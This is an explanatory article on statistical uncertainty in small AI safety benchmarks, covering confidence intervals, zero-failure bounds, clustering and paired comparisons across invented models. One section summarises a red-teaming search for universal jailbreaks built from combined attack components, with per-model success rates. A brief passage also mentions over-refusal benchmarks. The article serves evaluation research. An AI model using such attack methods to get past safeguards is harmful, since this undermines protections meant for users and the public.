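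Adding more automated graders is a poor substitute for human review. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on several types of request, graders agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

Reviewers also need to judge each response against the benchmark's full criterion. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of graders that look for factual errors, people reviewed 25 apparent false positives and found that none were false alarms. In 22 cases, the grader had found a real error other than the one the researchers had planted.

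Checking flagged responses cannot find the failures a grader missed, so people should also review a sample of the passes. When failures are rare, a small sample is unlikely to include a missed one. With a true failure rate of 1% and 80% sensitivity, only about one pass in 500 is a missed failure, and a random sample of 100 passes would include at least one about 18% of the time. Evaluators can estimate sensitivity better by giving the grader known failures, as MagicSchool did with a set of severe cases that should always fail. But the estimate will be too high if the known failures are easier to recognize than those in the test.

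## Uncertainty when there are few prompts

Even with perfect grading, 25 runs give only a rough estimate of a regime's true failure probability. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a procedure whose intervals are meant to contain the true probability in at least 95% of repeated tests. The usual procedures agree fairly well when a regime has many failures, but they can differ greatly when it has one or none, as most regimes in the invented example do.

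### Four intervals for one regime

The simplest method assumes that observed rates vary around the true rate in a bell curve, the normal distribution. With $k$ failures in $n$ runs and an observed rate $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If there are no failures, $\hat p$ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 25 clean runs proved that the system never fails. With one failure in 25 runs, the interval runs from −3.7% to 11.7%, which includes impossible negative rates.

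The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit is the failure probability at which a test would have only a 2.5% chance of producing $k$ failures or fewer. Its lower limit is the probability at which a test would have only a 2.5% chance of producing $k$ or more. For one failure in 25 runs, the upper limit solves

$$(1-p)^{25}+25p(1-p)^{24}=0.025,$$

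which gives 20.4%, and the lower limit solves $1-(1-p)^{25}=0.025$, which gives 0.1%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit solves $(1-p)^{25}=0.025$, which gives 13.7%.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but changes the standard error. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is why its width is zero when there are no failures. Wilson's method takes each possible failure probability $p$, calculates the standard error that $p$ would produce, and keeps $p$ if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

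$$(\hat p-p)^2\le 1.96^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

With no failures in 25 runs, dividing both sides by $p$ leaves $p\le 3.84(1-p)/25$. The upper limit is therefore 3.84/28.84, or 13.3%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure probability was before the test. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. After $k$ failures on $n$ prompts, the evaluator adds the failures to the first parameter and the passes to the second, which gives $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Someone who accepts the prior can say that the failure probability has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval, which is not a correct reading of a confidence interval.

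| Method | 0 failures in 25 | 1 failure in 25 | 10 failures in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −3.7% to 11.7% | 20.8% to 59.2% |
| Exact | 0% to 13.7% | 0.1% to 20.4% | 21.1% to 61.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 13.3% | 0.7% to 19.5% | 23.4% to 59.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 13.2% | 0.9% to 19.6% | 23.4% to 59.4% |

In regime 1, invented model A had 10 failures, C had one and D had none. A's exact interval lies entirely above D's, so the test clearly separates those two models. The intervals for C and D overlap almost completely.

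### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

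Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They accept that the normal method works when its assumptions hold, but argue that evaluators cannot easily tell in advance how large a test must be to meet them. The recommended intervals are about as easy to calculate and do no worse on large tests.

The simulations give little information about rare failures. The main simulations drew accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about 5% of them had a failure rate below 5%, and the additional simulations with fixed accuracies used failure rates of at least 5%. To partly fill this gap, the following table gives the share of tests in which each 95% interval contains the true failure probability, calculated from the binomial distribution for 25 independent runs.

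| True failure probability | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| 1% | 22% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% | 97% | 97% |

The normal interval performs badly because it excludes the true probability whenever a test has no failures. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true probability only 88% of the time when it is 0.5%, since a single failure in 25 runs puts their lower limits above 0.5%. When the true probability is 0.05%, the Bayesian interval never contains it, because the interval's lower limit is about 0.1% even with no failures. Evaluators can avoid this last problem by reporting only an upper limit, which is 10.9% after 25 runs with no failures.

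The exact interval is the only one of the four that guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true probability, as long as the runs are independent. For a claim that a severe failure is rare, this guarantee is worth the extra width. For regimes with moderate failure rates, the Wilson interval is narrower and usually the better choice.

Bayesian results also depend on the prior. If an evaluator replaces the uniform prior with a beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, the upper limit after the same 25 clean runs falls from 10.9% to 2.4%. This has the same effect as keeping the uniform prior and adding 98 clean runs to the 25 observed. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout so that the benchmark results determine the width of the interval.

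### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

When a regime has no failures, readers mostly want to know how high the failure probability could still be. The one-sided 95% bound is the probability at which $n$ clean runs would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 25 runs, the one-sided bound is 11.3%. The two-sided exact limit is higher, at 13.7%, because half of the two-sided interval's 5% error allowance goes to the lower limit. A report should state which kind it uses.

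When $n$ is large, the bound is about $3/n$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so $0.05^{1/n}$ is about $e^{-3/n}$, which is close to $1-3/n$. This approximation is called the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives 12% for 25 runs, slightly above the exact 11.3%, and 1.5% for 200 runs, which matches the exact bound after rounding.

By the same formula, evaluators need 299 independent runs without a failure to bound the failure probability at 1%, and 2,995 to bound it at 0.1%.

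### Bounds for one regime, every regime and the mean

Invented model D had no failures in any of its eight regimes. Three different bounds follow from that result, depending on the claim.

| Claim about invented model D | Calculation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One regime, chosen before the test | $1-0.05^{1/25}$ | 11.3% |
| Every regime at once | $1-(0.05/8)^{1/25}$ | 18.4% |
| The mean over the eight regimes | $1-0.05^{1/200}$ | 1.5% |

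A claim about every regime at once is harder to support because the evaluator could be wrong about any of the eight. Suppose the failure probability in each regime were just above 11.3%. Each regime would then have almost a 5% chance of showing no failures, and there would be about a 34% chance that at least one of the eight showed none. The evaluator would set the bound for that regime too low. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance among the eight regimes, giving each 0.625%. The chance of any error is then at most 5%, even if results in different regimes depend on each other.

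The bound on the mean is much lower because many moderately bad regimes would rarely all produce clean results. If $p_r$ is the failure probability in regime $r$, the chance of 200 clean runs is $\prod_r(1-p_r)^{25}$. For a given mean $\bar p$, this product is largest when all eight regimes have the same probability, so

$$\prod_{r=1}^{8}(1-p_r)^{25}\le(1-\bar p)^{200}.$$

If the mean failure rate is above 1.5%, the chance of a test with no failures is therefore less than 5%, however unevenly the failures are spread across regimes. The argument is valid only if every regime has the same number of runs.

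The three bounds are compatible. If D's failure probability were 11.3% in one regime and zero in the other seven, its mean would be 1.4%, and it would have a 5% chance of passing the whole test. If the probability were 11.3% in all eight regimes, that chance would be about 4 in 100 billion. Someone who uses D equally in all eight regimes can rely on the 1.5% bound. Someone who uses it in only one regime needs the 11.3% bound, or the 18.4% bound if they picked the regime after seeing the results.

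The 18.4% bound is higher than necessary when there are no failures in any regime. An evaluator who decided beforehand to base every bound on the total number of failures could claim a bound of 11.3% for all eight of D's regimes at once. But the same plan would give invented model A a bound of 58% in each of its seven regimes without failures, because the 10 failures in regime 1 would count toward every regime's bound.

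### Repeated runs of the same prompts

Running a prompt again shows how consistently a system handles that prompt, but not how it would handle a different one. Suppose a benchmark has 72 scenarios, runs each one 10 times and finds no failures. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.4%. If a system always fails a given scenario or never does, the nine extra runs of each scenario add no information, and the upper bound is 4.1%.

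If repeated runs of a scenario are independent, 0.4% is a valid bound on the average failure probability over these 72 scenarios, by the same argument as for D's mean, with scenarios in place of regimes. For the wider population of similar scenarios, the safe bound is 4.1%, provided that the 72 are a random sample of that population. The 4.1% bound holds however strongly failures cluster within scenarios, because at worst the repeated runs of a scenario add no information to the first run.

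Evaluators who know how strongly failures cluster can calculate a bound between these two. In the beta-binomial model, the bound is 0.6% if the correlation between runs of a scenario is 0.1, 1.4% if it is 0.5, and 3.2% if it is 0.9. But evaluators cannot estimate this correlation from a test with no failures, because every scenario has the same result. They have to take it from other data or use the 4.1% bound.

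Repeated runs are still useful for finding intermittent failures. A scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in 10 runs. But even after 10 clean runs of one scenario, the upper bound on its failure probability is 26%.

Published results do not always make clear whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal in four of 328 test cases. Treating each prompt as one trial gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.22% of responses. The rate per response is more relevant to users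 because they receive individual responses.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound does not show how strongly a clean result favors one hypothesis over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which divides the chance of the result if the system is the worse of two possibilities by its chance if the system is the better one. If the failure probabilities are $p_u$ for the worse system and $p_s$ for the better one, the ratio for $n$ clean runs is

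$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The ratio is 0.77 in Kaur's 520-prompt example, so someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system was the worse one should still think there is a 44% chance after a test with no failures.

The ratio for a test with exactly one failure is $\Lambda_1=(p_u/p_s)\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]^{n-1}$. The table applies both ratios to 520 prompts, assuming a prior belief of 50% and a better system that fails half as often.

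| Failure probability: worse system, better system | Belief in the worse system after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5%, 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01%, 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

If the worse system fails 1% of the time, it would normally fail about five times in the test, so seeing no failures is strong evidence that the tested system is the better one. Seeing one failure also favors the better system, because the worse one would usually fail more often. When failures are much rarer, seeing none hardly changes the odds, but seeing one nearly doubles the odds that the tested system is the worse one.

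Kaur calculates the failure probability at which one failure and a clean test shift belief by equal amounts. For 520 prompts and a better system that fails half as often, it is 0.133% for the worse system. Below that, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean test. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it is about 2.8% for a single regime of 25 prompts and 0.35% for all 200 prompts in the invented example. For most severe harms, one confirmed failure on a small benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result.

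The shift needed depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. A test with no failures then has to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. Suppose the safe system fails half as often as the unsafe one. If the unsafe system fails 1% of the time, the test needs 915 prompts. If it fails 0.01% of the time, the test needs 92,097.

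All these numbers assume independent runs, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each family. Under a beta-binomial model, the belief of 7% in the table's first row rises to about 22%. Clustering makes a clean result more likely for both systems, so the result is weaker evidence. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem with intervals when questions came in groups. In their simulations, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

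### A search that found no universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI, includes two clean results from a large test. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that obtain harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose. The intervals in the table are 95% Wilson intervals for the random attacks.

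| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Interval for the share of random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 hand-built attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |

The random search supports a clear difference between the two groups of models. The zero-failure formula applies to it because Timm and colleagues drew the attacks by a known procedure. With no successes in 1,000 attacks, the one-sided bound on the success probability of a random attack is 0.3%. If the random attacks were representative of all 100 million combinations, that bound would still allow about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The sample was spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, with about 43 random attacks for each, so the bound for any one strategy chosen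 in advance is nearly 7%. The automated grader may also have missed some near-threshold attacks, since it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks in a check against human labels.

Timm and colleagues also use the fact that they found no universal jailbreaks to estimate the cost of finding one. By the rule of three, a pool of the size they tested would contain at most about three universal jailbreaks on average. They therefore estimate, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using random search would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one. This figure is better understood as a bound on the average cost, since an attacker can be lucky. If 0.3% of random attacks worked, finding one that worked would take about 330 attempts on average, but an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

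The formula does not apply in the same way to the 500 hand-built attacks, because there is no defined population of attacks to which its bound of 0.6% could refer. The tester chose building blocks that had worked before and left out those expected to fail. As a result, 77% of the hand-built attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Combining the two sets would give a rate of 30%, which depends mainly on how many hand-built attacks the researchers included. The hand-built attacks also share building blocks and rely on one person's experience, so they may all miss the same weakness.

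A clean result against skilled attacks can still be strong evidence of safety. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails once, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach that ratio if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe systems, the ratio would be 0.67, and its failure would be weak evidence. To use this reasoning, evaluators need to know how often the campaign succeeds against each kind of system. The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that the hand-built attacks can break current models, but two models are too few to estimate those rates.

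Adaptive attacks are a further problem because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert who adjusts each one to the last reply as a single independent trial, and the expert would have to start over to make a second. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out because of their cost, although they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore calls the clean results "not a certificate of safety". The 0.3% bound covers only attacks drawn at random from the researchers' own building blocks, and a determined attacker could adapt or use other methods.

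## Uncertainty when there are few regimes

Benchmark results can support a claim about the tested regimes alone or about a wider population of similar regimes. If a product supports eight languages and evaluators test all eight, the regimes are fixed, and the uncertainty comes only from the limited number of prompts in each. If evaluators test eight of the many ways users might pressure a system, the regimes are sampled, and the result also depends on which eight they picked. For the invented model A, the 95% interval for the mean failure rate is nearly five times as wide when the regimes are treated as sampled as when they are treated as fixed.

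### Choosing between fixed and sampled regimes

The test results cannot show which kind of claim is appropriate. Economists face the same problem with data on people grouped by state, school or employer. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the answer depends on the study's design. They say researchers should widen their intervals to allow for grouping only if an experiment assigns treatments to whole groups or the population of interest contains groups that are missing from the sample.

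Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population of 100 groups, all of which appear in the sample. A treatment raises the outcome by one unit in half of the groups and lowers it by one unit in the rest, so its average effect is zero. The ordinary standard error of the estimated effect was 0.004, and the standard error adjusted for grouping was 0.100. The ordinary one was correct because any new sample would include the same 100 groups.

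The usual adjustment also assumes that the sampled groups are a small fraction of the population. Suppose a product supports 12 languages and evaluators test 8 of them, chosen at random. For invented model A, the standard error of the mean over all 12 languages would be about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points if the claim covered only the 8 tested languages and 5.0 points if those 8 came from an unlimited population.

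The questions in a benchmark can also be fixed or sampled. On this basis, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

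### Two standard errors for the mean

Let $\hat p_r$ be the realized failure rate in regime $r$ and $\bar p$ the mean of these rates. If the regimes are fixed, the standard error of the mean depends on the variation within each regime:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{R}\sqrt{\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\hat p_r(1-\hat p_r)}{n_r-1}}.$$

If the regimes are sampled, it depends on how far the regime rates are from each other:

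$$\text{SE}_{\text{sampled}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\hat p_r-\bar p)^2}.$$

For a 95% interval, evaluators multiply the fixed standard error by 1.96. With eight sampled regimes, they multiply by 2.36, from the t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, because eight rates give only a rough estimate of the spread across regimes.

| Invented model | Mean failure rate | 95% half-width, fixed regimes | 95% half-width, sampled regimes |
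|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2.5 points | 11.8 points |
| B | 5% | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| C | 1.5% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| D | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With sampled regimes, A's interval runs from −6.8% to 16.8%. The lower limit is impossible, and it comes from using a symmetric interval for very uneven data. When only one regime has any failures, the sampled standard error equals the mean, whatever the failure rate in that regime, so subtracting 2.36 standard errors from the mean gives a negative number.

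Replacing the negative limit with zero does not make the interval reliable. Suppose one regime in ten has a 40% failure probability and the rest never fail, so the true mean is 4%. A random sample of eight regimes would include none that can fail 43% of the time, and the interval would then run from 0% to 0%. Across all samples, the interval would contain the true mean only about 57% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

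B has the opposite problem. Treating the regimes as sampled rather than fixed halves the width of its interval, even though generalizing to untested regimes can only add uncertainty. If B had a 5% failure probability in every regime, chance alone would give its regime rates a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The observed standard deviation is only 1.9 points because B's 10 failures happened to be spread unusually evenly across the eight regimes. Reporting the wider of the two intervals is a simple safeguard.

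D's zero-width intervals are wrong for the same reason as the normal interval for a single regime with no failures. If the regimes are fixed, the exact upper bound on D's mean failure rate is 1.5%, as before. If they are sampled, the upper bound that holds for any population of regimes is $1-0.05^{1/8}$, or 31%. This bound is higher because extra runs in the same regime may add no information, as with repeated runs of one scenario.

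### How AI evaluators came to use clustered standard errors

An evaluator who treated A's 200 runs as independent would get a standard error of 1.5 points, but the sampled standard error is 3.2 times as large. When all groups have the same size, $M$, and the same correlation, $\rho$, between members, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives the ratio of the true variance to the variance calculated under independence as $1+(M-1)\rho$. With 25 prompts per regime, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance 3.4 times as large and the standard error 1.8 times as large.

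Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought these methods to language model testing. It gives formulas for standard errors when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites it for the finding that these standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive standard errors. Adoption has been slow, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

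Miller's formula works best when there are many groups. It has no correction for a small number of groups, so for invented model A it gives a standard error of 4.7 points instead of 5.0. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval's half-width is 9.2 points instead of 11.8. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that these intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely when tests were small.

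### Resampling whole regimes

The bootstrap avoids formulas by treating the observed data as the population. In the cluster bootstrap, evaluators draw eight regimes at random from the eight they tested, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the mean of the draw, repeat both steps thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the means as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this approach for questions with several paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

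With eight regimes, the method breaks down. The chance that a resample of A's results omits regime 1, the only one with failures, is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^8\approx 34\%.$$

A's mean is zero in those resamples. In the others, it is 5% times the number of times regime 1 appears, and the interval runs from 0% to 15%. B's interval runs from 4% to about 6.5% and can never go below 4%, because that is the lowest rate in any of B's regimes. Every resample for D consists of eight clean regimes, so D's interval has zero width. The bootstrap cannot produce a regime unlike those already in the data, and such regimes are the main concern for an evaluator who has sampled only eight.

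Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. A benchmark with 200 prompts across 8 regimes exceeds both minimums if the items are prompts, but for a claim about a population of regimes, the sample size is 8.

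Economists have studied small numbers of groups for longer. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on clustered standard errors can produce false positives far too often when there are few groups, and they usually recommend the wild cluster bootstrap instead. This method keeps every group and randomly changes the signs of the groups' deviations from a fitted model, but with eight groups there are only 256 possible combinations of signs.

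### A hierarchical model and its prior

A hierarchical model jointly estimates the failure rate in each regime and the spread between regimes. With the beta-binomial model, the evaluator chooses one prior for the mean failure rate and another for the correlation between runs in the same regime, and the test results update both.

The model pulls each regime's estimate toward the overall mean (partial pooling). With a mean of 5% and a correlation of 0.1, it would estimate A's failure probability as 31% instead of 40% in regime 1, and as 1.3% instead of zero in each clean regime. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimates would be 39% and 0.2%. They move less because, when regimes usually differ a lot, the model relies more on each regime's own results and less on those of other regimes.

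Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical models for tests with little data, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that standard errors and t-tests need roughly 20 to 30 results per group. Partial pooling helps when each regime has few prompts, but it cannot make up for a small number of regimes. With eight regimes, the model has only eight rates from which to estimate how much regimes differ, so the prior for the correlation has a large influence.

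The table shows this for invented models A and D with sampled regimes. Each row uses a uniform prior for the mean and a different assumption about the correlation.

| Assumption about the correlation | A: 95% interval for the mean | D: 95% upper bound on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prior used by Bowyer and colleagues | about 1% to 29% | about 18% |
| Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 0.1 | about 0.5% to 12% | about 4% |
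| No correlation | 2.8% to 9.0% | 1.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues' prior for questions grouped by task gives a 50% chance to correlations above 0.59 and about a 0.01% chance to correlations below 0.1. Their Bayesian method had the right coverage for grouped questions, but they generated the data from the same distributions as the priors, which favors that method. When they varied the distributions, its coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of intervals based on the normal approximation.

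The beta(1, 9) prior may be more realistic for regimes with many different prompts, since the estimated correlations within risk domains for the two agents in *SkillSafetyBench* were about 0.12 and 0.02. But those estimates are rough, and A's results are hard to reconcile with a low correlation. An evaluator who chose this prior for A would be relying heavily on evidence from other systems.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues assume nearly the opposite of what Bowyer and colleagues do. Their prior for the spread between domains, measured in log-odds, is a half-normal with a scale of 0.1. If the spread is 0.1 and a typical failure rate is 5%, then 95% of regimes have rates between 4.1% and 6.0%. The prior did little harm in their example because a model answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, which was more than enough data to outweigh it. The estimated accuracies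 were 47% and 84%. With 25 prompts per regime, the same prior would have much more influence.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating priors and checking them before the analysis by simulating results from them. Under a uniform prior for the mean, half of the simulated systems fail on more than half of the prompts. That may be reasonable for a difficult exam, but not for a safety test on which current models rarely fail. After the analysis, evaluators can show how much the prior matters by repeating the calculation with at least one prior that makes similar failure rates across regimes likely and one that makes very different rates likely. If the upper limit for D moves from 4% to 18%, evaluators should report both numbers.

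Hierarchical models can also separate sources of variation. Keller and colleagues fit generalized linear mixed models, a related type of model, to the results of 22 language models. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. Their results on "Penguins in a Table" varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than their results on "Formal Fallacies". More attempts at each question reduce only the uncertainty from variation between attempts. Similarly, more prompts per regime reduce the uncertainty within regimes, but reducing the uncertainty about how regimes differ requires more regimes.

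### Intervals for the any-failure count

When the regimes are fixed, the any-failure count is a lower bound on the number of regimes in which the system can fail, if people have confirmed the failures. The test gives no upper bound below 8 for any of the invented models.

If regimes are sampled at random, evaluators can estimate the share of the wider population of regimes that would show a failure when tested with 25 prompts each, as here. Each regime either shows a failure or does not, so evaluators can use the exact binomial interval, counting regimes instead of runs.

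| Invented model | Any-failure count | Exact 95% interval for the share of regimes |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 of 8 | 0% to 37% |
| A | 1 of 8 | 0.3% to 53% |
| C | 3 of 8 | 8.5% to 76% |
| B | 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |

B clearly differs from A and D, but the intervals for A, C and D overlap so much that there is little reason to rank those three models by count. Even for B, more than a third of regimes might show no failure in a test of this size. With 100 prompts per regime, more regimes would show a failure, so the intervals would estimate a different share of regimes, but they would be no narrower for the same count.

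These intervals are valid only if evaluators drew the regimes independently from a defined population. Most evaluators instead choose regimes that are important, easy to build or likely to cause failures. A count of 3 of 8 then describes those eight regimes, but the share of regimes with any failure in a wider population could be much higher or lower. The gap between hand-built and random attacks in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests showed how much the choice of regimes can change the result.

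### Regimes that test the same behavior

Eight regimes can also contain less information than their number suggests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), using eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's ability together with each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to find how many underlying abilities could account for the results.

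Three abilities explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single ability explained only 47% and fitted the data poorly.

| Ability | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing requests | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Handling of harm that depends on context | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order. OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, correlated negatively with both (−0.67 to −0.77). Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but its results were grouped with truthfulness, so the grouping does not always follow a benchmark's stated purpose.

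Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages of such benchmarks because similar benchmarks count the same behavior more than once. A model that refuses every request would have failure rates of 0% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 100% on OR-Bench-Hard, for a mean of 33%. Dropping SORRY-Bench, which tests nearly the same behavior as HarmBench, would raise the mean to 50%. The researchers recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

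Overlap also makes the intervals for the count too narrow. If B's eight regimes gave only as much information as three independent ones, its result would be more like 3 of 3 than 8 of 8, and the lower limit for the share of regimes with a failure would fall from 63% to 29%. For a model with a failure in one of three independent regimes, the interval would run from 0.8% to 91%.

This calculation only illustrates the size of the problem, because the study's correlations describe how benchmarks rank many models, not how one model's failures correlate across regimes. The number of abilities is also uncertain, since one of the study's statistical criteria favored two instead of three. Still, if two regimes rank models almost identically, a benchmark designer has good reason not to count them as independent samples.

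### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When evaluators test two models on the same prompts, they can compare the results prompt by prompt. Both models tend to fail more often on hard prompts, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Wang (2025) that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

An exact paired test uses only the prompts on which one model failed and the other passed. If the models are equally reliable, each of these prompts is equally likely to go against either one. Suppose that invented models A and C failed on different prompts, so 10 prompts went against A and 3 against C. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

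$$2\times\frac{\binom{13}{0}+\binom{13}{1}+\binom{13}{2}+\binom{13}{3}}{2^{13}}\approx 0.09.$$

By the usual 5% standard, the test does not establish that A fails more often than C, even on these eight regimes. An unpaired exact test also gives a p-value of about 0.09, because pairing gains nothing when the models share no failures. If two other models had 10 and 3 failures, and the second model's three were all among the first model's ten, the paired test would compare 7 with 0 and give a p-value of 0.016, but the unpaired result would not change. Evaluators therefore need to keep the results for each prompt, since they can't tell from the totals how many failures the models share.

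Evaluators can use the same approach to compare counts of regimes with any failure. For each prompt on which two models differ, they randomly assign the failure to one of them, then recalculate both counts. C's count is two higher than A's, but a gap of two or more would arise by chance about half the time. B's count is seven higher than A's, and if the two failed on different prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.8% of the time. In that case, the test would show a clear difference between A and B in the spread of failures, although their means are identical.

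These comparisons treat the regimes as fixed. If the regimes are a sample from a wider population, evaluators can calculate the difference in failures between two models in each regime and randomly reverse the signs of these differences. A has nine more failures than C in regime 1 and one fewer in each of regimes 2 and 3, for a total of seven more. Every combination of signs gives a total of at least seven in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 1. By this test, A's very bad result in regime 1 is no evidence that A would be worse than C across that population.

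B also has seven more failures than C, but the difference is one failure in each of seven regimes. Only 2 of the 128 combinations of signs give a total that large, so the p-value is 0.016. Part of this apparent strength comes from how evenly B's failures happened to be spread across regimes, as with B's narrow interval. If B and C failed on different prompts, the prompt-by-prompt test gives a p-value of 0.09, the same as for A and C.

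This regime-by-regime test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 5% unless the models differ in at least six regimes, because five differences allow only 32 combinations of signs. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) reports the same minimum for a related test in economics, which needs six informative groups at the 5% level and five at the 10% level. A benchmark with eight regimes is only slightly above the minimum of six, and regimes in which both models have the same number of failures don't count toward it.

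## Designing a small benchmark and reporting both numbers

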